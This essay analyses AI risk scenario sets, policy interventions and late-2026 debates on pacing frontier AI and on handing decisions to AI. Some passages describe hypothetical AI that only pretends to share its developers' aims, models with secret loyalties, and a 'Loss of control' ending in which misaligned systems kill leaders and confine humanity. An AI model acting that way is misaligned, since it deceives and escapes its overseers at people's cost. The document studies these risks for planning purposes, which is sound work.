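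The scenarios leave out any policy response from the UK government so that officials can test how a proposal would fare in each one. The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the set, treating highly capable AI as a given and dropping the two scenarios in which progress slows. It also reinterpreted the remaining uncertainties, so that "access", for instance, came to mean whether the health system has the infrastructure to use AI at scale. A department planning for hospitals evidently needed different axes from those that suit the government as a whole.

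### From 512 combinations to ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind the "Plateau" scenario described earlier, began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI. It set aside those that were mainly causes of other factors, such as a global recession, and those that were mainly effects, such as job losses. Nine yes-or-no factors remained:

- AI agents can do ordinary office tasks on their own.
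- AI can make AI research at least three times faster.
- Guardrails prevent large-scale misuse.
- Developers can align AI even when people can no longer judge its work.
- The leading US developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
- One developer is at least a year ahead of all others.
- The weights of a very large model are public.
- The US and China have both launched huge projects to win a decisive advantage.
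- At least 20 countries, including the US and China, have agreed binding limits together with the EU.

Nine such factors have 512 combinations. The team removed many by ruling out certain pairs and triplets of settings. One rule excluded an arms race in a world where AI can't speed up AI research, because governments would have less reason to race. Another excluded unsolved alignment in that world, because the team considered it less of a concern there. A third excluded a clear front-runner combined with a narrow US lead and no treaty. The last excluded powerful public models that nobody misuses on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers.

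Applied strictly, these four rules would leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The first three alone would leave 280, so the last rule, a judgement about relevance, removes 70 more. The team then made a larger cut by sorting the remaining combinations into about ten types by similarity. Twenty outside experts then commented on drafts, and some of their comments changed the set. For example, the arms-race story originally ended in open conflict, until reviewers argued that a long standoff was also possible.

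CFG published five scenarios, each with two endings.

| Scenario | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A bright winter | Decentralised mayhem |
| Big AI | The agent economy | Silicon blackmail |
| Diplomacy | Licensed utopia | Unstable pause |
| Arms race | Hot war | Multipolar world |
| Take-off | The cognitive revolution | Loss of control |

Take-off begins with companies using AI agents to automate their own research. Some researchers at the leading company suspect that its systems only act as if they share the company's aims, but executives dismiss the concern because progress is so fast. By 2030, AI runs entire organisations and people approve its recommendations.

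In "The cognitive revolution", this goes fairly well. Economies grow by more than 10% a year and most countries pay everyone a basic income. Many people withdraw from politics, since they can no longer follow or influence what happens. In "Loss of control", most of the AI systems turn out to have been misaligned all along. Drones kill dozens of leaders within 24 hours. The systems, whose goals conflict, agree to build a successor that will pursue a compromise. By 2196, 220 million people remain in comfortable reserves that they are not allowed to leave.

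### Where the four routes fall

Neither set started from the four routes, so it would be unfair to expect a perfect match. But a planner choosing precautions needs to find each route somewhere in the scenarios.

| Route | UK update | CFG |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Part of "security" | Its own factor, and the ending "Loss of control" |
| Misuse | Another part of "security" | Its own factor, and the ending "Decentralised mayhem" |
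| Power concentration | "Distribution", mainly among companies and countries | A factor for a leading developer, and the ending "Silicon blackmail" |
| Gradual disempowerment | Spread over adoption, labour displacement and security | No factor, but much of "The cognitive revolution" |

The UK's security axis combines alignment, control, malicious use and how well people understand how models work internally, so the same score can describe different situations. Slow Burn and Transformation Economy both score 4. In Slow Burn, AI agents still surprise their operators by deleting emails, while defences mostly keep up with attackers. In Transformation Economy, AI generally does what its operators want, but serious malicious use continues. Money would seem better spent on alignment research in the first world and on defence against attackers in the second, but a planner who looked only at the scores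 would not see why. One axis may be enough for an official deciding how far to trust AI with a public service, because both problems are reasons for caution.

The distribution axis measures how many companies and countries compete at the frontier, how far behind open models are and what access costs. It doesn't distinguish a company that answers to courts and shareholders from one whose chief executive has installed a secret loyalty in its models. It also doesn't cover who gives the orders inside a government. The ruler with the obedient army would score low on distribution and high on most parts of the security axis. No scenario in the table above combines that profile with the highest capability. The only scenario with the highest capability is Take-Off, where AI is badly misaligned.

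The 2023 set had two scenarios in this region, "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "AI on a Knife Edge", and the second scored 4 for safety. The update merged them because they overlapped, and lowered the score to 1. Someone who tests an alignment programme on the new set will see it help in Take-Off, but no scenario shows what a few people do with very capable AI that obeys them. Take-Off does describe a partnership between the US government and its leading AI companies that holds extreme power, so a careful reader could ask what the partnership would do if the alignment programme worked.

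CFG's nine factors separate misuse from misalignment, which is an advantage over the UK set. The presentation loses much of this advantage because it sorts the five scenarios by only two variables, pace and centralisation. "The cognitive revolution" and "Loss of control" start from the same position on both variables, although the difference between them is whether the AI is aligned. None of the ten endings is a coup by someone with obedient AI. Concentrated power appears mostly as a few dominant companies, as in "Silicon blackmail", where American firms that the European economy depends on threaten to leave and then suspend their services.

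Gradual disempowerment is the hardest route to find in either set. The Government Office for Science warns that people could become increasingly disempowered in Transformation Economy even if AI systems remain secure. In CFG's set it is most visible in the happier of two endings, where the systems "no longer act solely in human interest" and most people have accepted this. Kulveit and colleagues would probably call this a catastrophe in progress. Davidson might call it a good result, provided that the AI looks after people better than they could themselves. The story is useful because it allows both readings, whereas anyone scoring it from good to bad would have to settle the dispute first.

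### Axes that are already good or bad

Some scenario sets have several axes and still produce a ranking. In 2024 the OECD built four scenarios on a grid with safety and responsibility on one axis and inclusion and access on the other. The scenario that does well on both axes is the ideal, and the one that does well on neither is the worst case. The other two do well on one axis at the expense of the other, and the OECD calls them suboptimal.

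More safety and more access are each better by definition, so anyone can pick out the best and worst corners of the grid without knowing anything about AI. Only the ranking of the other two corners, each high on one dimension and low on the other, depends on how much safety is worth compared with access. Those two corners are the most informative because governments do face that choice, for instance over the release of model weights.

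The axes also describe what global governance achieves, so the grid is better suited to discussing goals than to testing policies. A scenario in which governance has secured safety already assumes that some policy worked. CFG's factor for a narrow US lead over China doesn't assume a good or bad outcome. A narrow lead could encourage recklessness, or it could stop one country from dominating the rest.

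One way to test an axis is to ask whether a reasonable person could prefer either end. The UK's distribution axis passes, because wide access limits monopolies but also helps criminals. Its security axis fails, because nobody wants AI that evades control. An axis that fails may still be necessary, since whether AI obeys its operators greatly affects which precautions to choose. But if every axis fails, the set will resemble a single scale from good to bad.

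### Different axes for different crises

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, start from what a government would have to do in an emergency. They argue that governments mostly prepare for the dangers they predict are likely, which works badly for unfamiliar dangers. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread.

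Their remedy is a library of varied scenarios, but collecting these casually is risky too. Of the 15 scenarios that the US government once used to decide which emergency capabilities it needed, 12 involved terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was also skewed towards terrorism. So the team chose three yes-or-no axes in advance for each class of crisis and looked for a published scenario to fit each of the eight combinations.

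| Class of crisis | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is the AI in few hands or many? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI been improving itself? |
| Power concentration | Does anyone intend it? | Is the actor authorised to use AI this way? | Does AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biological weapons | Does anyone intend it? | Is the actor authorised? | Few hands or many? |
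| AI and cyberattacks | Does anyone intend it? | Few hands or many? | Does AI act without human approval? |

Legitimacy is a good axis for scenarios about power concentration because it separates cases that would look the same on a single scale of concentration. A general who hijacks military AI and a president who legally replaces the civil service with AI may end up equally powerful, but a court or a police force could respond much more easily to the general.

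For each of 28 scenarios, the team asked whether a given government capability would apply, whether officials could use it without preparing first, and whether anything could replace it. They also rated its benefits and side effects. Each capability combines an action and a target, such as containing a deployed model or cutting off computing power.

The pilot covers only 13 of 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice by members of the team, and Mengesha and colleagues describe the rankings as tentative. In this pilot, scenarios in the same class differed in their needs about as much as scenarios from different classes. If that holds up with more raters, a government needs to know more than whether a crisis belongs under "loss of control" or "power concentration", and the four routes are too coarse for some decisions.

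The classes did differ in how ready existing institutions were for them. Institutions could handle parts of a biological or cyber crisis as it unfolded, but they were less ready for loss of control or a seizure of power. Responding to some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitutes, so a government that had built most of them might still fail.

The team also compared its library with the UK's scenarios and judged that every crisis could happen in at least two of the five worlds. The UK set is therefore more useful for describing the background to a crisis than for predicting which crisis will happen. Most of the library fits Take-Off better than Slow Burn, so a government that expects slow progress would still have some reason to discount the library.

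Mengesha and colleagues do not include gradual disempowerment among their classes. They preferred classes with a clear trigger or a tangible harm, because these show when a crisis begins and where to intervene. That is sensible for an emergency plan, but it excludes a danger that may have no identifiable start.

### Letting the failures choose the axes

In all of these sets, people choose the axes before they know which ones will affect a decision. Scenario discovery reverses the order. David Groves and Robert Lempert described the method in 2007 and applied it to long-term water planning in California. In 2010 Benjamin Bryant and Lempert described it more fully, using a proposed US renewable energy standard as the example. Scenario discovery is part of robust decision making, which RAND researchers developed to find plans that perform acceptably across many futures when nobody can agree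 on how likely each future is.

The analyst starts with a policy and a computer model of the world it would operate in. They run the model hundreds or thousands of times, varying all the uncertain inputs, and mark each run in which the policy misses its goal. An algorithm then searches for a short list of conditions that most of the failures share and most of the successes don't. That list becomes the scenario, which the analyst can name and write up as a story.

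Two measures show how good the list is:

coverage = failures that meet the conditions ÷ all failures

density = failures that meet the conditions ÷ all futures that meet the conditions

As an invented example, suppose an analyst simulates a licensing rule for advanced AI in 1,000 futures, and it fails in 200 of them.

| Conditions | Futures that meet them | Failures among these | Coverage | Density |
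|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| One developer leads by more than a year | 400 | 190 | 95% | 48% |
| The same, and the regulator depends on that developer for expertise | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| Both, and an election is less than a year away | 90 | 85 | 43% | 94% |

Each extra condition raises density and lowers coverage. The third row is probably the most useful because its two conditions account for three-quarters of the failures, are few enough for an official to remember, and suggest a remedy, which is to give the regulator its own experts. The last row predicts failure more reliably but misses more than half of the failures.

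The number of countries with advanced AI isn't among the conditions in this example because it made little difference to whether the rule failed. It might be the first condition listed for an export ban. Scenario discovery therefore gives each policy its own axes, based only on the differences that affect whether that policy works.

A density of 83% means that the rule failed in 83% of the simulated futures where both conditions held. This isn't the probability that the rule would fail under those conditions, because the analyst didn't choose futures in proportion to how likely they are. Simulating more futures in which the leading developer behaves well would lower the figure without changing the actual risk. If the analyst defines failure only as "the outcome is bad", they are again judging futures on a single scale, though now they do so for a particular policy and then search for causes.

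Mengesha and colleagues write that testing plans across many possible futures has "yet to be applied seriously to AI". Their pilot follows the principles of robust decision making, but people rated the scenarios by hand, and they used no simulation to search for the conditions under which a plan fails.

The main obstacle is building a reliable model. A water planner can simulate rainfall, population and reservoirs with some confidence because each has a long record, but there is no comparable record of how armies behave once AI has replaced most of the soldiers. A model of a coup would largely repeat its author's assumptions, and the algorithm would return those assumptions as findings. Narrower questions seem easier to model, such as when limits on chip exports stop delaying a rival, or how fast wages would have to fall before a tax on AI profits could no longer replace them. An analyst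 could also replace the simulation with expert ratings of a few hundred short scenarios, but expert time would then be the limit, as it already was for a matrix of 28.

### The price of more axes

The choice of which combinations to keep is partly subjective. CFG acknowledges this and published its rules, so readers can challenge them. The rule most worth challenging excludes futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them. If every future with powerful open models also includes large-scale misuse, a policy of spreading access to prevent a monopoly will look worse than it should. "A bright winter" corrects this a little, since open models spread there without disaster, but they are mostly older or smaller ones.

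Scenario sets also become outdated. At the lowest capability score in the UK update, AI in 2030 supports scientific discoveries but can't drive breakthroughs on its own. The AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came three months after the update was published. One result in mathematics doesn't show that AI can do the same in biology, but the lowest score may already be too low to include in a plan for 2030. Raising it would also mean revising Slow Burn and Open Frontier, which both depend on it.

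Neither the UK office nor CFG says how likely its scenarios are. CFG considered doing so but decided that readers would learn more by taking each possibility seriously. Without probabilities, it is hard to judge a policy that helps in one scenario and hurts in others. Suppose a precaution gains 10 points of value in Take-Off and loses 2 in each of the other four UK scenarios. If all five are equally likely, it gains 0.4 points on average. If Take-Off has only a 10% chance, it loses 0.8. A planner can't choose without assigning some probabilities, and simply counting scenarios unintentionally assigns 20% to each. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their library, where whatever the team happened to include acts as a hidden weighting.

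This precaution breaks even when Take-Off has a one-in-six chance, so the planner only needs to decide whether the chance is higher or lower than that. People who disagree about almost everything else may be able to agree on this.

The last drawback comes from the stories. Adding detail makes a future easier to imagine but less likely, because every added event also has to happen. A chain of ten events has only an 11% chance of happening in full, even if each has an 80% chance once the previous ones have occurred. Yet people tend to judge detailed stories as more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group to estimate the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and another to estimate the chance of a Californian earthquake that would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, although an earthquake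 in California is only one of the ways such a flood could happen.

CFG's account of "Loss of control" includes bird-sized drones, a named successor and a population count for 2196. These details may make a reader worry more about that particular takeover than about misalignment in general, and the reader may look for drones when the warning signs would be something else. CFG gives each scenario two endings, which partly guards against this, because a reader who has seen the same events lead to two outcomes is less likely to mistake either one for a forecast.

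## Which interventions look valuable under each framing?

Scenarios can show that a precaution helps in one future and does harm in another, but a funder still has to decide what to pay for next. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk, asked attendees for a probability of disaster and a list of priorities. Attendees' probabilities were a poor guide to their priorities.

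### What one summit wanted more of

Fifty-nine attendees agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and individual estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should, at the margin, put more or less effort into several areas, with answers from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

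| Area | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state | +0.78 |
| Better futures (improving the futures in which civilisation survives) | +0.51 |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | −0.14 |

Someone who had heard only the 25% might well have guessed that this group wanted more work on misaligned AI. Even the organisers found the slight lean against it surprising. But the question was about extra effort, and what extra effort achieves depends on more than the size of the danger:

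gain from extra money = size of the risk × share of the risk that the money removes

Suppose a funder puts the risk of misaligned takeover at 15% and human takeover at 5%. Another $10 million would remove either 0.5% of the first risk, which many people already work on, or 3% of the second, which few do. The money would lower the risk of misaligned takeover by 0.075 percentage points or the risk of human takeover by 0.15, so it would do twice as much good if spent on the smaller risk. These numbers are invented, but one respondent reasoned in a similar way about bioterrorism. This person wrote that national security agencies would probably deal with bioterrorism, so the community should spend its effort on authoritarian rule, which those agencies were more likely to bring about.

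The −0.14 is also an average across two groups that disagreed. Respondents who expected AI able to do more than 90% of today's jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, and those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. The survey didn't collect reasons, but people who expect such AI soon may think nobody will solve alignment in time, while those who expect it later may hope the existing field will solve it.

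Respondents also defined "disempowerment" differently. One would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were left. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was quite possible but not necessarily bad. A third wondered how much control most people have over their time even today. A person who expects a benevolent AI to run the world could therefore report a high or low probability of disempowerment, depending on how they define it.

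The first of the critics' two main complaints was about who answered. One critic wrote that invitations went largely to people with similar views and that the reading list included widely read memos arguing for more work on human takeover, so the result partly reflected what the organisers had circulated. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. This is a better response to the objection about the memos than to the one about invitations. Another reader pointed out that people who think advanced AI is far off are unlikely to become leaders in AI safety.

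The other complaint was that "at the margin" is ambiguous. Someone who wants the whole field to grow can give every area a positive score, but someone who assumes a fixed budget has to take effort away from some area. If 43% of respondents scored misalignment at +1 for the first reason and 57% scored it at −1 for the second, the average would be −0.14, even though nobody thought the problem was unimportant. Because the ambiguity affects every area, the order of the three scores is more reliable than the minus sign on misalignment's score. The order is still only evidence of what one community believes.

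### Alignment research and checks on insiders

Take a planner who only wants P(doom) lower, and who counts extinction and permanent rule by AI as doom but not a human dictatorship. (A planner who counted dictatorship as well, and calculated carefully, would have to separate the routes anyway.)

Alignment research is the obvious choice for this planner because it acts directly on misalignment. Experiments such as the ethics training of older Claude models show that it can change what models do.

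Separating the routes lowers the estimate, because obedient AI is also useful to attackers and would-be rulers. The effect on gradual disempowerment is unclear. Firms and ministries have more reason to hand work to AI they can trust, but trustworthy AI could also warn people about what they are giving up. Only 15% of the summit's respondents put technical safety research among the three fields most in need of significantly more resources, which placed it tenth of 14, well behind advocacy and policy. This may be partly because companies already have commercial reasons to pay for alignment research.

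Checks on insiders would make a coup harder and catch some misuse by employees. A company could record how its staff use its strongest models, require a second person's approval for dangerous requests, and let outsiders search those models for secret loyalties. People who watch how a company uses AI internally may also notice when the AI itself misbehaves, which is the only reason the P(doom) planner would fund these checks. They do almost nothing about gradual disempowerment, because it can happen without anyone breaking a rule.

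In the invented World 1, the alignment programme and the legal limits on who may command AI work better together. Alone, the programme lowers the 30% chance of a bad future by 2 points, and the limits lower it by 4. If a planner adopts both, the chance of misalignment falls from 10% to 6% and that of power concentration falls from 10% to 7.2% (10% × 1.2 × 0.6), which brings the total down to 23.2%. This 6.8-point reduction is larger than 2 + 4 because the limits also remove part of the risk of power concentration that the programme adds.

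Evidence on insider checks is thin but growing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Outsiders can evidently learn important things about a company, but measuring the pace of its research is different from noticing that an executive has asked a model to plan a seizure of power. An evaluator will probably find only what the agreement with the company allows them to look for.

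### Safeguards against misuse

Developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious customers and protect the weights from thieves. Governments can help defenders, for example by stockpiling vaccines. Anthropic has described operations it detected and shut down, which is direct evidence that some of these measures stop attacks. There is also evidence that they don't stop enough. In October 2026 a hacker used AI agents to break into more than a hundred company websites, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

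A planner who cares only about P(doom) would spend much more on protection against engineered pandemics than against hacking or fraud, from which humanity can usually recover. If the planner considers each route to a bad outcome separately, hacking matters more, because someone trying to take over a country could use it to seize control of weapons or communications.

The effect on power depends on the kind of safeguard. A refusal that applies to everyone, including the company's own executives, restrains a would-be ruler as well as a terrorist, whereas a rule that reserves the best model for approved users restrains only people without approval. There is sometimes a good case for reserving access. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes an urgent effort to disclose serious flaws that AI had found in the core infrastructure of the internet. Defenders benefit from finding such flaws before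 attackers do. The harm to the balance of power is small if their head start lasts weeks and several independent organisations share it, but much larger if one agency keeps the best tools for years.

### Slowing development or centralising it

A slowdown comes closest to protecting against every danger, because it gives people more time to deal with each one. It looks excellent to someone who only wants to lower P(doom), provided it lasts long enough and people use the time.

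A slowdown's effect on power concentration depends on who slows down. If the leading company is six months ahead and delays by nine months alone, its rival gains a three-month lead. Whether this is dangerous depends on the rival. A shared slowdown avoids this problem but gives power to whoever enforces it. One contributor to a debate about gradual disempowerment argued that states could use force to uphold a ban, and that the harder question is why the parties would agree to one. The contributor thought AI might help them find terms they could all accept.

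Merging all advanced development into one project would also end the race, at least inside the country or alliance that ran it. The project could work more slowly, and there would be fewer targets for theft. The P(doom) planner may well support it if the alternative is a dozen hurried competitors. The drawback, which is clearer when the routes are separated, is that whoever controls the project has exclusive access to the most capable AI in the world. Merging could either reduce or increase gradual disempowerment, because less competition means less pressure to hand decisions to AI, but everyone would depend on a single institution. Even the gain against misalignment is uncertain, since nobody outside the project could catch its mistakes.

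Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argue instead, in *People must remain in control of the future*, that commercial competition gives people choice and helps prevent power from concentrating. OpenAI has an interest in staying independent, but the argument is sound within limits. Competition between companies does less to restrain a government that can give orders to all of them.

### An AI representative for everyone

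An AI representative would advise one person and act for them. It might read their contracts, negotiate their pay or tell them which proposed laws would leave them worse off. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, lists AI representatives as one of his three preferred remedies for gradual disempowerment. He writes that if everyone had a competitive and aligned representative before they lost their influence, this would resolve most of the problem.

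Greenblatt also favours mandatory interoperability, which would require AI companies to let outsiders fine-tune and align their models. People could then choose an assistant that answers to them rather than to the company that trained it. This is meant to spread power as open models do, while keeping the weights secure. He ranks several popular ideas lower, including spreading AI through the economy, improving human abilities in general, and studying how to align a whole civilisation, which he thinks representatives could work on later. He spent about an hour and a half on the ranking and isn't especially worried about the problem. He doubts that it would disempower every human, though he finds it plausible that a small group would end up with far more power.

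Readers raised several objections, and some of them are serious.

- *Timing.* Before AI is good enough to replace people, results depend on the skill of whoever uses it, so corporate lawyers and government departments will get more from it than an ordinary worker will. Once AI is good enough for the user's skill not to matter, the worker has already lost their bargaining power.
- *Unequal strength.* One reader imagined relying on an old, weak model while the government ran tens of thousands of much better ones. The government's systems would probably talk the representative round.
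- *Control of the supplier.* Somebody has to train the representatives and pay for the computing power of people who no longer earn wages. A government could insist, quite reasonably on the surface, that every representative obey the law first, and then rewrite the law.
- *Nothing to bargain with.* A worker whom robots outperform at everything has no labour to withhold, and good advice doesn't change that.
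- *Conflict.* Billions of advocates, each loyal to one client, could produce deadlock or even war unless something helps them reach agreement. A small share of those clients would be ruthless.

Another reader noted that letting outsiders adjust a model doesn't stop a company from keeping its best model to itself. Preventing that would require companies to release new models to the public more often, which Greenblatt also suggests.

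The objection about control had the best reply, which is that "the powers that be" are many groups with conflicting interests, so some would try to corrupt the system and others would defend it. Courts and elections survive in roughly the same way. The objection about timing is harder to answer, but it also suggests acting now, while people still have wages and votes. A representative could help them use both to get the legal protection it would need later. Supporters add that governments rarely adopt untested methods, so people who want to use AI for negotiation or collective decisions should start building a track record now.

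The P(doom) planner has little reason to fund any of this. AI representatives don't prevent an AI takeover, and if they are misaligned, everyone's affairs are handled by agents they can't trust. Representatives could also help violent people make plans. They look valuable only to someone who treats preserving people's influence as a separate goal.

### The six interventions compared

In this table, E marks an effect that people have observed on a small scale, and A marks one that rests on argument.

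| Intervention | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration | Gradual disempowerment | Value if only P(doom) counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Lowers (E) | Could raise or lower (A) | Raises, unless someone checks the operators (A) | Unclear (A) | High |
| Checks on insiders | Lowers slightly (A) | Lowers among insiders (A) | Lowers (A) | Little effect (A) | Low to moderate |
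| Safeguards against misuse | Lowers slightly (A) | Lowers (E) | Raises if a few people keep the best models (A) | Little effect (A) | High for pandemics, low for most other attacks |
| Slowing development | Lowers (A) | Lowers (A) | Depends on who slows and who enforces (A) | Lowers (A) | High if long enough |
| One central project | Probably lowers (A) | Lowers (A) | Raises greatly (A) | Unclear (A) | Possibly high |
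| AI representatives | Little effect, or raises (A) | May raise (A) | Lowers if they are strong and widely shared (A) | Lowers (A) | Low or negative |

Only two of the 24 effects are marked E, and both come from an early step on the route. Experimenters have changed how models behave in tests, and companies have stopped particular attacks, but nobody has observed a change in the probability of catastrophe. The directions of the effects are therefore reasonable guesses, and some are probably wrong.

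Alignment research, a long slowdown and possibly the central project rank near the top in the last column. Checks on insiders and AI representatives rank higher in the other columns, where the central project is the riskiest choice for anyone who fears a dictatorship.

### How fast, and who decides

In September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Among the risks he named there were loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption. On 30 November, in Part 2, he set out five principles for legislation:

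- Companies assess the risks of each new frontier model.
- Governments or licensed third parties test the models.
- Embedded evaluators work inside the companies.
- A speed limit prevents AI from building its own successors without human involvement.
- The government can govern the pace of frontier AI, including by blocking training or release when the risk is unacceptable.

He also objects to picturing AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how people build and govern AI. This is a good argument against using an unconditional P(doom) to decide what to do.

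Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei says the extra time helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The Straits Times sees the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of commercial pressure on Anthropic, which had gone public that month.

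Some critics think the plan is far too weak. Häggström had earlier compared the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop the car rather than slow down. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once AI begins to improve itself. At 14 days each, the waits would total 84 days.

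The actual delay could be shorter. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates it using a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone AI that fully automates AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. A six-week delay to a single training run gains only two or three days, because the rest of the research continues. These are medians from a very uncertain model, but they are more informative than the length of the wait alone.

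Lifland supports the waiting period and thinks the 14-day trial is useful practice. He and Amodei disagree about how much time alignment needs. Lifland expects it to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants to pause AI research immediately and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because people would lose its benefits. His September essay also proposed working with China on safety, but he relies on that cooperation less than Lifland does.

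Lifland's main concern is misalignment. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, explicitly focuses on minimising existential risk, although there are other reasons to slow down. Amodei gives more weight to which countries have the technology. His caution about a pause is reasonable if a Chinese lead would be only slightly better than extinction, but the case for Lifland's plan is stronger if such a lead would be bad but far better than extinction. Forecasts of when AI will arrive can't settle how much better it would be.

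In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) instead asks first who should have the power to set the pace. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Amodei's company is winning the race and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. There is some basis for this suspicion. In October, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticised a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that was weaker than one already before Congress and arguably made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. However, Anthropic has also accepted outside evaluators and a delay that no law required.

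Anthropic's waiting period covers only one use of a new model, research that makes future models more capable. It would not stop a company from using the model from the first day to plan its business strategy or influence politicians. The wait slows the growth of a leader's advantage, which helps a little against power concentration, but the embedded evaluators would have to provide most of the protection. These measures address gradual disempowerment the least, since a firm could replace all its managers with a model that had passed every test.

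### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals Congress had by early December 2026 for regulating the most advanced AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main power |
|---|---|---|
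| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release of an advanced model without approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal. It is the only one that deals directly with AI that improves itself, because the regulator could require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and so in effect ban fully automated AI research. It also makes developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. That judgment seems right for someone whose first concern is misalignment. The bill's main weakness is that, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, most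 of its other measures would take 18 months to start, which means mid-2028 if it became law in January 2027.

Ranking policies by strength also puts them on a single scale, and the order is less clear to someone who fears a seizure of power. Government evaluators could catch a chief executive who was building a private army of loyal AI systems. They would be less reliable against a president, who appoints the Commerce Secretary. Independent testers would be harder for one leader to control, but companies that choose and pay their own testers might control them. Liability for unintended actions may not cover a coup, because an AI that helps its owner seize power does what the owner intended. A bill could combine the SAFE AI Act's standards with testers who answer to several institutions, without losing much protection against misalignment.

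None of these powers is aimed at gradual disempowerment. A required level of human oversight comes closest, but as described it covers how companies develop AI, not how banks, courts and ministries use it.

### Should people hand decisions to AI?

In late November 2026, that second kind of oversight became the subject of a public quarrel. In the Axios news article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI once it is safe to do so. Their argument resembles the one for self-driving cars. If AI drives more safely than people, insisting on human drivers leads to more deaths, and the same could apply to medicine or disaster prevention. Amodei had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical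 cases" over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Rival executives objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a handover of society to AI, and Altman said that people should have agency over the future. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already lectured at Harvard against what he calls the "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson quotes him as saying that people in the industry share this view because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

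Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a conversation that fits Ball's account. An employee of a large AI company said that superintelligence would leave humanity under the permanent rule of an AI, with luck a benevolent one. He said this wasn't his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying. That ranking is hard to dispute, but it is a reason to accept AI rule only if no third future is available, and it doesn't show whether one is. Someone who described the same futures by who holds power and whether people can take it back would at least notice that an option was missing.

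Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) explains the distinction Amodei drew between an AI that governs society and an AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He opposes the first and often welcomes the second, but would slow or stop some uses that threatened severe job losses or let AI build its successors without enough supervision.

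Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, also reports Amodei's complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". The complaint has some merit, because all these companies sell AI that does more and more unsupervised work. Five days later, though, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which could be raised as safety measures and human abilities improve. That proposal is more than a slogan, though its effect depends on where the limits are set and who enforces them.

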